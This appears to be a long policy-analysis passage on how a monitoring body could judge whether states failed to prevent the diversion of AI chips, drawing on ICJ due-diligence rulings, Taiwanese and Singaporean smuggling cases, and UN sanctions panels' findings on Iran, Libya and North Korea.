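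The ICJ returned to due diligence in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It listed what the duty to prevent environmental harm may require: appropriate measures that take account of current science and international standards, risk assessments, and notifying and consulting other states. It also restated the point about private conduct. According to Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, a state is not responsible for private emissions as such, but may be responsible for failing to regulate them with due diligence. Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) likewise concludes that inadequate regulation of private actors may breach a state's obligations.

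This opinion concerns the environment, but the ICJ relied on its genocide and river judgments to explain due diligence, which suggests that the idea applies across fields. If so, a government that had left chip dealers unregulated could not defend itself by saying that private dealers had done the smuggling.

### What it did after a warning

Under the Law of the Sea Convention, a state with clear grounds to believe that a ship is not under proper control may report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied this rule to illegal fishing and added that the flag state must tell the reporting state what it did. A chip agreement could copy the rule with hardly any changes.

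A warning makes the analyst's work much easier because it gives her a date from which the government knew about the allegation, and she can compare that date with what happened next. If customs officers searched the warehouse three days after a warning and found it empty, the government probably did its duty. If they searched it six months later, the government probably did not, unless it can explain the delay.

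A warning has to give officials information they can act on. In 1981 Nicaragua told the United States that it had acted against arms traffic when it received precise information, and could not act without it. The United States then refused to supply details, saying that disclosure would endanger its sources. The court took this refusal into account, observing that continued cooperation against the traffic did not seem to have depended on Nicaragua alone. For chips, a useful warning would include a serial number, a company name, an address and a date. If officials were told only that diverted servers were passing through their ports, their government might be obliged to review its controls, but it would be unfair to blame it for not finding a particular crate.

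If a monitoring body suspects that officials are involved, sharing the details with the government is risky, since those officials might pass them to the smuggler. One solution is to give the government the address only when inspectors are already in the country and can go to the warehouse with its officers on the same day. If the officers refuse to go, that is better evidence than a slow reply to a letter.

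Nicaragua promptly took steps to close an airstrip after the United States raised the matter. The ICJ treated this promptness as a strong indication that smugglers had used the airstrip, but it did not conclude that the government had organized the flights. An analyst should make the same distinction. She can treat the closure of a warehouse as evidence both that diverted servers passed through it and that the government acted when told. If analysts held prompt action against governments, governments would have a reason to act slowly.

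### Poor and overstretched states

A government with 30 customs inspectors can't do what a government with 3,000 can. The cases above give some support for leniency toward governments with fewer resources. The Nicaragua judgment took account of the country's limited means, and in *Bosnian Genocide* the state had to use the means "reasonably available" to it. In the climate opinion, the ICJ wrote that the measures due diligence requires vary with each state's capabilities, from the most developed states, which have resources and technical capacity, to the least developed, which have little ability to transform their economies.

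Some of this reasoning does not transfer to chips. The court relied partly on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which comes from the climate treaties and reflects rich countries' far greater emissions over time. The court treated it as a guide to interpreting environmental law in general, but a chip agreement would not be environmental law. If the parties wanted a standard that varies by country, they should write it into the treaty.

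In the same opinion, the ICJ also called the standard of due diligence for the climate "stringent" because the risk is universal and urgent. The seabed judges had already said in 2011 that riskier activities require more care. Scher and colleagues justify their draft agreement by citing a risk of human extinction, so a state that joined it would have trouble arguing that chips need only routine attention from customs.

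The two lines of reasoning conflict less than they seem to, because a state usually has more choice about hosting a trade than about its geography. Nicaragua could not avoid having borders in the jungle. A government that sets up a free-trade zone, registers companies in an afternoon and earns fees from them has chosen to host the trade, and can limit it to what its inspectors can supervise. It could require large servers to enter through one airport, or license only dealers whose premises an inspector can visit. Neither measure needs advanced technology. Weak capacity can therefore excuse a government for missing a well-disguised crate, but is a much poorer excuse for not requiring dealers to have a license.

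Rich states can be overstretched too. A port in a rich state that handles thousands of lawful servers a week may miss more smuggled ones than a port in a poor state that handles ten, but the rich state can pay for more inspectors. If a poor state has turned down an offer of training or equipment, the analyst should count what was offered among the means available to it.

This answer leaves a fairness problem. *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), by the law student Shivam Kumar, describes the three-tier system that the United States announced in January 2025 and rescinded in May. Countries in the middle tier, which included most of the Global South, could each receive about 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years before license requirements applied, and had no forum to contest their classification. A finance minister in such a country might reasonably ask why she should spend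 scarce money policing a technology that other governments ration. Kumar's objection is weaker against an agreement that the country negotiated and joined, but it still applies if the United States and China hold the only vetoes.

A standard that is too strict would also give hubs a reason to stay outside the agreement, where they would have no obligations under it. A sensible monitoring body would offer poor members inspectors and equipment early, and keep its harshest findings for governments that refused this help.

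### Applying the questions to chip hubs

Singapore's case against Megaspeed shows what the four questions would add. Singapore had no agreement to breach when Megaspeed reportedly imported the processors, but suppose one had been in force and the roughly 50,000 processors unaccounted for really had gone missing.

Customs declarations would have revealed such large imports to officials, but officials could have learned that the processors later left the company's sites only by comparing the imports with a register or a physical count. Singapore could hardly use Nicaragua's defense, because it is a wealthy city-state and its inspectors could easily reach the company. The investigation for alleged false declarations about servers would count in the government's favor, but the analyst would also need to know whether Singapore had a rule against the diversion itself and how soon after the first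 warning the investigation began.

A government would usually be judged less harshly if the chips only passed through one of its airports. Officers there may have just a few hours with a crate that nobody has declared for import, and they may not know what is in it. Unless somebody warned them, or the same freight agent kept sending similar crates, there would be little basis for finding that the government failed to prevent the diversion.

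Customs checks would not help in Johor, Malaysia, where Chinese companies lease data centers and the chips never move. If an agreement restricted who may use large clusters, the government would have to supervise data center operators. *From Compute to Coercion* proposes a form of state due diligence in which governments require computing infrastructure providers to identify customers, keep records, report defined kinds of high-risk activity and suspend access in specific cases. How much a government asks of a provider would depend on the severity and likelihood of the harm, what is known about the risk, the means available, and the provider's control over the infrastructure and leverage over the customer.

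The paper is about influence operations, cyber operations and surveillance that fall short of the use of force, rather than smuggling. It does not claim that companies themselves owe due diligence under international law. Still, its approach suits a small hub, because companies would do most of the daily checking and the government would only have to check the companies.

A dishonest provider would keep false records, and Megaspeed is itself a cloud company. A government that relied on providers' reports without ever visiting a data center would fall short of the vigilance that *Pulp Mills* requires. It also could not claim credit for the American rule of November 2026 that makes some overseas data centers identify their end users, because under the ITLOS opinion a state's own measures must include ways to monitor and enforce compliance.

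### Taiwan's forgery charges

In the summer of 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors were investigating the alleged diversion to China of about 50 servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth around $21 million. According to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia's Most Advanced AI Servers Reached China Despite US Export Controls*, the servers allegedly stayed for a while in a Taiwanese data center, so that they appeared not to have left the island, and then went through Japan and Hong Kong. By the end of July, the investigation had led to the detention of seven people, including a manager whom several news organizations identified as an Nvidia employee.

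According to the same article, Taiwan had no law specifically criminalizing the export of advanced AI chips to China, so prosecutors pursued charges that included document forgery and breach of trust. This may be correct, but the article cites no statute, and a more general law could have covered the exports. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires permits for exports of listed strategic goods and makes some unpermitted exports a crime. Prosecutors may have decided against using it because the servers were not on the relevant list for China, or because forgery was easier to prove. An analyst would need to read the act and the control list in force on the day the servers left before concluding that Taiwan's law had a gap.

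Even if the gap was real, there is a reasonable case that forgery charges would be adequate enforcement under an agreement. ITLOS let each state choose laws that fit its legal system, and smugglers who hide a destination will often need a false document. Taiwan's authorities also carried out three rounds of searches, and a court ordered the manager's detention without visits, which may be more than many governments with a specific chip law would do.

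However, forgery law covers false documents, not exports. A dealer who sold the same servers to a buyer in Shanghai with accurate paperwork would not have forged anything. The alleged lies were in end-user and customer-checking documents, which sellers collect largely because of American export rules, so without those rules there might have been no document to forge. Breach of trust is also limited, because it protects a company against its own staff and would be hard to apply to a smuggler who owned the company.

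The penalties might also be too small. ITLOS required penalties that deter violations and take away the profits. With servers worth roughly $420,000 each, a fine meant for falsifying business records would do neither. The analyst would have to check whether the courts could also confiscate the proceeds.

In the first months of an agreement, forgery prosecutions would be good evidence that a government was trying to prevent diversion. After that, they would not be enough, because a government that had promised to require approval for transfers would also need to make unapproved transfers a crime. If a party still had only its forgery law two years later, and its prosecutors had to let an exporter go who had shipped 50 servers without approval but forged nothing, the analyst could reasonably find that the government had failed to prevent the diversion.

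## How sanctions panels have found that a state failed to prevent a transfer

A sanctions panel usually has the weapon, some answers from manufacturers, and a letter or two from the suspected government. It seldom sees that government's customs, inspection or prosecution records. The UN panel on Yemen had little more than the usual evidence when it reported in January 2018 that Iran had failed to prevent transfers of missile and drone technology, and it did not know who had supplied the technology. An analyst who traces servers to a country and gets no explanation from its government would be in a similar position.

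The Houthis, an armed movement from northern Yemen, took control of the country's government in January 2015. A coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing them on March 26. On April 14 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 2216. Paragraph 14 requires all states to take the necessary measures to prevent arms from reaching the Houthis and their allies, who then included the forces of former president Ali Abdullah Saleh.

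### The missile remnants in Riyadh

On November 4, 2017, parts of a ballistic missile fired from Yemen landed inside the perimeter of Riyadh's international airport. In response, the coalition announced the temporary closure of every land, sea and air route into Yemen. Members of the panel arrived in Riyadh two weeks later, and *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (Himmiche, Rosenfeld Carvajal and colleagues, 2018) describes what they examined there.

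Saudi authorities had brought missile remnants from four attacks to two military bases. Two sets were of little use, because the panel had too little time to examine the debris from May 19 and the missile fired on July 26 turned out to be a slightly modified older type. The more useful remnants were the rear section of a missile fired on July 22, which the Saudis had recovered from the water, and the missile of November 4, which was the most complete. The panel returned in December after a further attack, but nobody had yet found any of that missile's debris.

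Because Saudi Arabia was a party to the war and had collected most of the evidence, the panel visited four places where debris had fallen on November 4 and plotted them on a map. All four lay along the flight path that Saudi Arabia had reported. This supports the Saudi account of the attack but does not prove that every part at the military base came from that missile. The panel could not verify the flight paths of the other missiles.

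The missile's range was the first sign that it was new to Yemen. The Yemeni army had owned at least 18 Scud-B missiles and 90 longer-range North Korean missiles of the Scud-C type, which can fly about 600 kilometers. Yemeni engineers could extend that to about 670 kilometers by making the missile lighter. The missile of November 4 flew about 1,040 kilometers according to air defense system data, or about 940 according to another estimate.

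The experts then compared its construction with three known types and found that it resembled the Iranian Qiam-1:

- Its fuel tank sat behind the tank for the oxidizer, the chemical that lets the fuel burn. Among known missiles of this class, only the Qiam-1 and the obsolete Scud-A have that layout.
- It had nine valves on its tanks, where a Scud-C has four.
- A pipe allowed the crew to fill the fuel tank while the missile lay flat, for example in a cave.
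- It had no stabilizer fins.

The missile's body was aluminum alloy, while the Qiam-1's is steel. The panel concluded that the missile was a lighter version of the Qiam-1, made by the same designers to fly farther. Three housings from the steering system bore a logo very similar to that of Shahid Bagheri Industries. A circuit board carried the letters SHIG, which the panel took to mean Shahid Hemat Industrial Group. Both companies are subsidiaries of Iran's Aerospace Industries Organization.

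The welds within each section of the missile were of factory quality, but somebody had joined the sections to each other with crude welds and painted over them with a brush. The panel inferred that the sections had entered Yemen separately, in crates about four meters long instead of twelve, and that Houthi engineers had assembled them. It thought the sections had most likely come ashore by boat and then traveled over land from the eastern province of Mahrah. It did not describe any seizure of a missile section along the way.

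### Drones and a truckload of chemical equipment

Ordinary commercial parts in a shipment of drones gave the panel a paper trail that it lacked for the missile. On November 27, 2016, guards at a checkpoint near the Yemeni city of Marib stopped a truck carrying the components of at least six Qasef-1 attack drones and some parts for up to 24 more. The Qasef-1 was virtually identical to the Ababil-T, which is made by an Iranian state-owned company. The panel asked the makers of the parts whom they had supplied.

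A South Korean company supplied a servo, a small motor that moves a control surface, to the Tehran firm Tehran Hobby in mid-2015. A trading company paid for it through an Emirati bank. The manufacturer of a voltage converter supplied another Tehran firm, Arman Optimized Systems. At first Arman paid from an Iranian bank and took delivery directly. From August 2015 it asked for delivery to a logistics company in Hong Kong and paid from a bank there. The panel saw this change as a sign that somebody wanted to disguise the destination.

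These two sales help to date the transfer, which the UN Secretary-General's staff had been unable to do for the weapons they examined. If the parts reached Iran after the embargo began and were in Yemen by November 2016, the drones must have gone from Iran to Yemen while the embargo was in force. However, the panel's list of parts gives no serial or lot number for either the servo or the converter, so it is unclear how firmly the sales records connect to the pieces on the truck.

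Inquiries about most of the other parts were inconclusive. The engine's apparent maker called it a counterfeit, the propeller company did not answer, and the satellite compass's manufacturer said it had shipped the compass to an Indian firm, which denied receiving it. Comparing gyroscopes was more promising. One from a Qasef-1 had the serial number 2218, and an identical model from an Iranian drone recovered in Iraq had the number 2301. The panel thought both very possibly came from the same source.

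In January 2017 Emirati forces near Marib captured a consignment of pumps, vessels and electrical equipment, including two tanks almost identical to those that store oxidizer for Scud missiles. The panel tried to trace 16 components and connected five to Iran. Iranian companies had made two of them, and foreign manufacturers had sold the other three to Iranian buyers. Two of these sales were before the embargo, in August 2014 and February 2015. The third, of a Turkish hydraulic unit, was in May 2015, so the consignment probably left Iran after that.

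The panel listed the 16 components as parts of a mixing unit, but its finding against Iran concerns the storage tanks, which were in the same shipment. Much of the equipment was standard in chemical or food factories, although improvised fittings suggested somebody had adapted it.

### From an Iranian part to the Iranian state

The documented traces ended at companies such as Tehran Hobby, and no document showed who held the missile between its manufacturer and the Houthis. The panel wrote that it had "no evidence as to the identity of the supplier, or any intermediary third party". In the next paragraph, it found Iran in non-compliance with resolution 2216 because Iran had not provided information on any change of custody and had therefore "failed to take the necessary measures to prevent" the transfer. The panel used nearly the same wording for the tanks and the drones.

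Set out in full, the argument about the missiles needs five premises:

1. Iran manufactured the main sections of the missiles.
2. The sections reached the Houthis after April 14, 2015.
3. Resolution 2216 required Iran to take the necessary measures to prevent such a transfer.
4. Iran did not explain how the sections had left its custody.
5. If a state does not explain how missile sections left its custody, it did not take the necessary measures to keep them from being transferred.

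The panel stated all of these except the last, without which the conclusion does not follow.

The evidence of Iranian manufacture is good. The logo is the weakest part of it, because Iran answered a tracing request by denying that the logo belonged to the company the panel had named. The panel then asked about a company with a similar name but had not received a reply when it reported. The design evidence doesn't depend on the logo, but it is limited because the panel apparently had no Qiam-1 to take apart and had to enter "not known" for two internal features in its comparison.

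The panel dated the transfer by elimination. Saleh's relations with Iran were poor until he left office in 2012, and the panel knew of no such transfer under his successor. That left about nine weeks between the Houthi takeover and the first air strikes, when a transfer would have breached no embargo on the Houthis. The panel considered a transfer in those weeks unlikely, because the Houthis would then have received complete missiles and fired them as soon as the bombing began. The first flight beyond 600 kilometers came only in October 2016. This reasoning is plausible, but the panel did not address the 19 days between the first air strikes and the embargo, and a group that had received missile sections might have needed a long time to assemble them. The panel wrote "almost certainly", but I would call a later transfer probable.

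Iran's duty is the least controversial premise, because the embargo bound every UN member. That duty is to take measures, so the transfer alone doesn't establish a breach.

Broadly speaking, Iran also gave no account of how the sections left its custody. The panel sent tracing requests to the manufacturer's government on November 26, December 11 and December 14, 2017. It wrote to Iran about the logo on December 9 and 12 and told Iran of the finding on December 15. The report went to the Security Council's sanctions committee on January 9, about a week before the experts visited Iran for further discussions. The panel annexed Iran's response to the published version but kept the finding.

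The unstated premise is much more convincing for missile sections than for servos. Few organizations can build a ballistic missile, and a government normally knows where its missiles are. If thieves had taken the sections or Iran had sent them to another country, Iran could have said so. As in the Corfu Channel case, a bare claim of ignorance would not have been enough. Iran was also better placed to explain than Albania was, because it would have had the factory's records.

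But a government has no particular reason to know what a hobby shop did with a small motor. The finding on the drones depends on the match with an aircraft from a state-owned manufacturer, because Iran's silence would prove little without it. The finding on the storage tanks is the weakest of the three, because private companies could have assembled such a shipment without any official noticing.

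The panel also never described what Iran did or failed to do. It cited no gap in Iran's export law, no unguarded factory and no port without inspections. A government could in principle have had good controls and lost the sections to a corrupt officer, although his conduct might then count as the state's own. Iran may also have sent the missiles deliberately, in which case "failed to prevent" understates what happened. The panel did not have to decide whether the transfer was deliberate, because a state that deliberately supplies arms has also not taken the necessary measures to prevent their supply.

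This reasoning would be hard to apply to AI chips, which are more like the servo. A foreign company makes them, private firms trade them, and the government of the country where a trace ends may never have handled them. If that government had listed the missing servers in a register under the draft agreement, its silence would count much more against it, because it would have promised to know where they were.

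### Where the panel held back

The panel did not always treat a state's failure to reply as proof. Emirati forces reported at least three sea mines in the Yemeni port of Mukha that matched the shape and size of a mine shown at an Iranian arms fair in 2015. The panel asked Iran about this type of mine and whether it had been exported, but got no reply. It reported the resemblance but did not find Iran in non-compliance. It had photographs of the mines but no traced components, and it gave no evidence of when the mines had arrived.

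The panel also declined to make a finding about remote-controlled boats laden with explosives. The Emirates had seized one and shared information with the United States and a private research company, but had not given the panel the access it needed, so the panel said it could not confirm that the technology had reached Yemen after the embargo began. It instead found the Emirates in non-compliance for denying it unhindered access and for failing to send the committee the required reports on the seizure.

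The panel could make that finding without inferring anyone's intentions or precautions, because the Emirates had a duty to report and had not done so. A monitoring body for chips could make a similar finding just as easily whenever a government failed to update its register or refused an inspection. The Emirati case also shows that a government can provide the evidence against another state and still obstruct the investigation.

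### Iran's reply

In a letter of January 22, 2018, Iran claimed that the panel had relied on "fabricated evidence provided by Saudi Arabia", according to Davenport's *Russia Blocks Rebuke of Iran*. Iran also pointed out that Yemen had owned ballistic missiles before the embargo, and wrote that it had "no policy to transfer or to manufacture arms in Yemen". Security Council Report's *S/2018/145* (2018) lists a letter in which Iran's ambassador rejected the panel's conclusions.

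The point about old stocks is correct, but it does not answer the evidence, because the panel had compared the debris with those stocks. A claim that the debris was fabricated would be a better defense if Iran could support it. Saudi Arabia controlled the debris, but a forger would have had to build large parts of an unknown missile and deliberately weld them together badly.

Iran's statement about its policy does not address the panel's finding, because Iran could have had no policy of arming the Houthis and still have failed to stop an officer or a company from doing so. To rebut the finding, Iran could have described its controls on missile sections and explained how they might have failed.

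On the day the Security Council voted, the Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs again rejected the allegations and accused the United States and Britain of distracting attention from the coalition's attacks in Yemen (*Press Release on U.N. Security Council Resolution on Yemen*, 2018). Iran's position changed little afterward. Iran (2024) told the Security Council that it remained committed to resolution 2216 and called new American accusations baseless.

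### The vetoed resolution

Security Council Report's *Yemen* (2018) describes a dispute over the panel's report in the Security Council's sanctions committee on January 23, 2018. Russia and China insisted that the panel had not met the standard of evidence expected of UN experts, partly because it had no information on the chain of custody. The United States replied that the panel could reasonably reach its conclusion when Iran had not explained how the material came into Houthi hands.

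Both sides had a point. The panel didn't need to name a supplier to find a failure to prevent, so the missing chain of custody did not invalidate its finding. But information on custody would have shown whether the missile sections came from a guarded military depot or through a series of traders, and therefore what Iran could have done to stop them. The American argument relies on Iran's silence in place of that information, a premise the panel left unstated.

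On January 30 the US ambassador, Nikki Haley, took Council members to see missile remnants in Washington. Britain then drafted a resolution to renew the Yemen sanctions, and its language on Iran became weaker with each version:

| Date in February 2018 | What the British draft said about Iran |
|---|---|
| 16 | Condemned Iran's violation and decided that the Council would take additional measures |
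| 22 | Replaced "violation" with "non-compliance", the panel's own word, as the Netherlands had proposed |
| 23 | Dropped the condemnation, expressed "particular concern" at the panel's findings and stated an intention to take additional measures |
| 26 | Took note of the findings "with particular concern" and no longer mentioned additional measures |

Diplomats here chose "noncompliance" as the milder term, whereas in the South Korean nuclear case it was the serious term, and the IAEA's board avoided it. Failing a duty to prevent is a breach whichever word diplomats use, so an agreement on chips should define such terms in advance.

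Russia vetoed even the last version, which eleven members supported. Bolivia also voted against it, and China and Kazakhstan abstained. The Council then unanimously adopted a Russian text that renewed the sanctions and the panel's mandate without mentioning Iran.

UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2018), the record of the meeting, contains the Russian ambassador's reasons. He objected to "unconfirmed conclusions and evidence" and called some of the panel's conclusions selective. He argued that the Council should not judge the report before its sanctions committee had evaluated it, and that any text that might lead to enforcement had to rest on verified facts. Davenport reports that Russia also argued that the United States and Saudi Arabia had fabricated the evidence, but the ambassador did not say this in his speech before the vote.

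The demand for verified facts is reasonable, but waiting for the committee would have given Russia a second veto, because sanctions committees decide by consensus. Bolivia objected on grounds of sovereignty, and its delegate called it irresponsible to accuse other governments in the region without evidence, according to the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2402 (2018), Security Council Renews Sanctions against Yemen* (2018). The summary includes no explanation of why the panel's roughly 24 pages of technical analysis on the missile did not count as evidence.

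Supporters of the draft sometimes overstated the finding. The British ambassador repeated it accurately, saying that Iran had failed to take the necessary measures, but the American representative said that the draft called out Iran "for giving the Houthis the tools to threaten Yemen's neighbours". The United Nations' summary of the meeting misreported the British ambassador as raising concern that Iran "had provided" the weapons. Readers are likely to remember "failed to prevent" as "supplied", so an analyst who writes it could add that she has not found that the government supplied anything.

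The day after the vote, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, and the United States (2018) issued a joint statement that kept to the panel's wording, expressing grave concern that Iran was in non-compliance "by failing to prevent" the transfers. The finding therefore had some diplomatic effect, but no Council decision backed it. The monitoring body in the draft agreement could likewise make a finding that its Executive Council does not back.

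### How the Yemen panel's wording changed

In its later reports, the Yemen panel put less weight on the Iranian state. In January 2019 it observed that the Houthis were relying less on complete or partly assembled weapons from abroad and more on imported components for weapons they built themselves. In January 2020 it reported that they were receiving commercial parts, such as drone engines, from industrialized countries through intermediaries, as well as finished weapons, some of which had technical characteristics similar to those of Iranian arms. In January 2021 it reported growing evidence that "individuals or entities" in Iran were supplying significant volumes of weapons and components.

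The 2021 wording is stronger than the 2018 wording about the suppliers, because the panel placed them in Iran instead of saying that it had no evidence of who they were. But it is weaker about the state's responsibility, because an "entity" could be a unit of the Revolutionary Guards, a state-owned factory or a private trader. Shipments by the Guards would be Iran's own acts, but if a trader made them, the panel would again have to ask what the government did to prevent them.

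The panel could have asked that question. Paragraph 14 of resolution 2216 covers supplies from a state's territory or by its nationals, so regular shipments by people in Iran would call for an explanation from the authorities.

The changing supply probably explains some of the shift. When the Houthis received whole missile sections, the panel could argue that only Iran could have made them, but it could not argue this about a commercial engine. The panel also relied more on seizures from dhows, the traditional boats that carried arms across the Arabian Sea. Boats have crews, owners and navigation records, which lead investigators to individuals. The experts may also have wanted to avoid another fight in the Council after the veto, but I know of no public statement in which they said so.

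### The Libya panel

The Libya panel has named states more readily. The embargo's main provision, paragraph 9 of resolution 1970 (2011), requires states to take the necessary measures to prevent arms from reaching Libya "from or through their territories or by their nationals". Like the Darfur embargo, it covers ships and aircraft under a state's flag. A single shipment could therefore place this duty on four states: the state it left, the state it passed through, the broker's home state and the ship's flag state.

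Paragraph 9 covers weapons, training, technical assistance and other help with military activities. A government can breach it by sending its own instructors or by letting a private company send instructors.

This breadth makes a finding easier to reach but harder to interpret. In December 2019 the panel reported that Jordan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates had supplied weapons routinely and sometimes blatantly, which is an accusation about the governments' own conduct. In its 2026 report it found Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye in breach. Readers cannot tell from such a list alone whether a government shipped arms, allowed them through a port or neglected to control a company. Because these accusations are very different, a monitoring body should state beside each country's name which one it is making.

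Such a finding is also easier for a UN panel to make than it would be for a monitoring body, because the panel reports to a committee that may do nothing. If a monitoring body's finding could lead to a ban on chip sales to the country, the government would be entitled to know exactly which of its acts or omissions had caused the breach.

### Brokers for North Korea

Two cases from the UN's North Korea panel concern private firms in countries that showed no sign of wanting to help North Korea. In July 2013 Panama stopped the North Korean ship *Chong Chon Gang* on its way from Cuba. The authorities found about 240 tons of arms, including two MiG-21 fighter jets, under more than 200,000 bags of sugar. Cuba acknowledged the weapons were its own and said it was sending them to North Korea to be repaired and returned.

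In its 2014 report, the panel concluded that both the shipment and the transaction between Cuba and North Korea violated the sanctions. Because Cuba had admitted sending the cargo, the panel did not have to infer anything about Cuba's precautions. The arms were also hidden under sugar, which made it hard to present the voyage as an innocent mistake about the law.

The private actor was Chinpo Shipping, a Singapore company that had paid about $72,000 for the ship's passage through the Panama Canal. Singapore prosecuted the company, and in 2016 a court fined it 180,000 Singapore dollars. On appeal, the High Court overturned the conviction under the sanctions regulations but upheld another for transferring money without a license. A government that investigates and prosecutes a broker has a good defense against the claim that it failed to prevent a transfer, even if part of the case fails. The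 appeal would still be a reason to ask whether its regulations needed amending.

The other case began in 2016, when authorities intercepted an air shipment of military radios on its way from China to Eritrea. The boxes carried the name of Glocom, a company that advertised itself as Malaysian. The panel reported in 2017 that Glocom was a front for Pan Systems Pyongyang, a North Korean firm that the panel linked to the country's main intelligence agency. Two companies registered in Malaysia had helped run the business.

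The panel attributed the operation to North Korea and its front companies, and asked Malaysia whether it would expel one of the people involved and freeze the companies' assets. After the case became public, Malaysian police said the authorities were striking the companies off the register. The panel's request gave Malaysia a specific allegation and specific steps to take. If Malaysia had ignored it and the companies had kept trading, a finding against the government would have had a much firmer basis than the companies' Malaysian addresses.

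In the comparison below, the UN panel on Yemen made the first four findings and the North Korea panel made the rest.

| What investigators traced | Company or person in the chain | What the panel faulted the state for | Evidence that connected the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile sections in Saudi Arabia | Supplier unknown | Iran: failing to prevent the transfer | Design match with the Qiam-1, markings, and no account of custody |
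| Drone parts near Marib | Tehran Hobby and Arman Optimized Systems | Iran: failing to prevent the transfer | Match with a state-made drone, sales to Tehran after the embargo, and no account of custody |
| Storage tanks near Marib | Iranian makers and buyers of components from the same shipment | Iran: failing to prevent the transfer | Five components linked to Iran, and no account of custody |
| Explosive boat seized by the Emirates | None identified | The Emirates: denying access and failing to report the seizure | The missing access and reports |
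| Cuban arms on the *Chong Chon Gang* | Chinpo Shipping, which paid the canal fee | Cuba: its arms transaction with North Korea | Cuba's acknowledgment that it had sent the arms |
| Glocom radios bound for Eritrea | Glocom and two companies registered in Malaysia | Malaysia: questions about the companies, but no comparable finding | Company registrations in Malaysia, which show where the firms were but not what officials knew |

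## Hearing the state: requests, silence and the standard of proof

An analyst can count a government's silence against it, as the Yemen panel did with Iran's, only if she first asked the government for something it could have supplied. She also has to ask because the government may have a good answer. For example, its customs officers may have seized the missing server last year and still have it in a storeroom.

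### What to ask for

A panel's coordinator normally signs a request for information, and the UN Secretariat sends it to the government, company or person concerned, as Kapoor explains. Vague questions tend to get vague answers. In 2021 the North Korea panel, worried that joint research might help North Korea's missile designers, asked China about the nature of the work behind 11 papers that North Korean and Chinese institutions had published together in 2019. According to the panel's report in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2021), China replied that there were no prohibited exchanges or joint studies, which nobody could check. Universities in Cuba, Indonesia, Syria and Vietnam gave more helpful answers about their own ties with North Korea, naming law, language, tourism and education as the subjects involved.

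A request about a diverted server should give the serial number, the last documented custodian and the period missing from the trace. It should ask for records that would exist whether or not the government did anything wrong.

| What to ask for | Who holds it | What it could show | Time to allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The custodian's registration file | The company registry | Who ran the firm when it took delivery | 5 days |
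| The custodian's import, export and transit declarations | The customs service | Whether servers left, and what officials saw | 5 days |
| Logs of inspections and of warnings received | Customs and the ministry in charge of chips | What the government knew and did | 5 days |
| Warehouse receipts, invoices and payments | Private firms and banks | Who held the server next | 30 days |
| Access to the custodian's premises | The government and the occupant | Whether the server is still there | 24 hours |

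The limits of five days and 24 hours come from the draft agreement. Scher and colleagues halved the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-day limit for answering such questions because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may prove too long. Five days is reasonable for files that a ministry already has, but too short for a warehouse's invoices if officials first need a court order. The 30 days in the table is a rough allowance for that. A government could send its own records within five days and the rest later.

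The analyst should include at least one request whose answer she already knows. For example, she could ask for the customs declaration for a lawful shipment after the exporter has given her a copy. If customs officers return an accurate copy, she can put more trust in their statement that they found nothing on the missing server. She should also ask which databases they searched.

### Hearing the government before publication

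The UN Security Council's working group on sanctions recommended in its 2006 report that panels identify their sources as far as possible, corroborate their findings and give those they name as violators a right of reply. This guidance is not binding. *Resolution 1732 (2006)* only takes note of it "with interest" and asks the Council's subsidiary bodies to take note as well.

The *Compendium* (2015) of the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions, which five governments sponsored, advises a panel to discuss its draft conclusions with every state it intends to name and to leave time for the state to send more information. If the state still disputes a conclusion, the panel should print the state's position in the report itself. The organizers saw this as a form of due process, and also expected governments to supply better information if they knew they would be heard.

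The compendium does not represent a consensus, and some panel members told the organizers that standard procedures could reduce their flexibility and independence. This objection is weaker for a chip-monitoring body, which would have permanent staff and repeatedly handle similar cases.

Sharing a draft can alert a smuggler, which could spoil a national prosecution. The High Level Review therefore recommended that panels give the names of suspected individuals and companies to the sanctions committee in confidence and leave them out of the published report. The analyst can likewise show a government her conclusions about its conduct but withhold the broker's name until the police have searched his office.

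She should keep a log of when she sent each letter, when the government received it, how it replied, and what it refused and why. The North Korea panel quoted governments' replies in its text and reproduced them in annexes, so that readers could compare the two. It also recorded disagreements among its own experts. In a footnote to its account of a North Korean missile test in March 2021, it noted that two of them thought the nature of the projectiles was unclear. A footnote like that would help a government decide which parts of a finding to contest.

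### When silence counts against a government

Governments often leave panels' requests unanswered. The North Korea panel reported in 2021 that more than half of its requests for information had received no reply. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2024) counts replies by country. Between November 2023 and October 2024, the panel sent 126 letters to 45 states and received 50 replies in time for its report. Twenty-two states, including Canada, Norway and Sweden, had not replied at all. The United States had answered none of the five letters it was sent, while Russia, which was also sent five, had answered them all.

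It is unlikely that all 22 had something to hide, and a reply is not a sign of innocence. The Libyan Arab Armed Forces, who control eastern Libya and whom the panel accused of smuggling fuel, answered all six of the panel's letters and sent 556 pages in response to its previous report.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the usual rate of reply matters. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a government tolerated a diversion. If guilty governments ignore 80 percent of such letters and innocent ones ignore 60 percent, silence raises the chance only to 25 percent. If innocent governments ignored just 5 percent, silence would raise it to 80 percent.

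The most obvious way to lower that second figure is to give governments a duty to answer. In 1999 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled that governments must answer a dispute panel's requests for information, and that a panel may draw inferences from a refusal. Ignoring a binding request is also a breach in itself, like the Emirates' failure to report the boat they had seized. But an overstretched ministry may miss a deadline for innocent reasons, so she should send a reminder and offer help before she treats its silence as evidence.

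Silence also means more when the government must have the record, as it would with its register of chips, than when it may not, as with a private warehouse's invoices. If it must also log its inspections and produces no log, it probably kept none or does not want it seen, and either counts against it. The Libya panel reasoned similarly about cargo airlines, which have their own flight papers and so have little excuse for not producing them. It listed "limited, inaccurate or no information" in reply to its questions as a sign of covert or illicit activity, alongside more than a dozen others such as false consignees and a missing website.

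The analyst should then compare the missing reply with the government's other replies. If the government has answered nine letters within a week and ignored only the one about a particular warehouse, she has good reason to look harder at that warehouse. If it answers nobody, she can infer very little from its silence about any one case.

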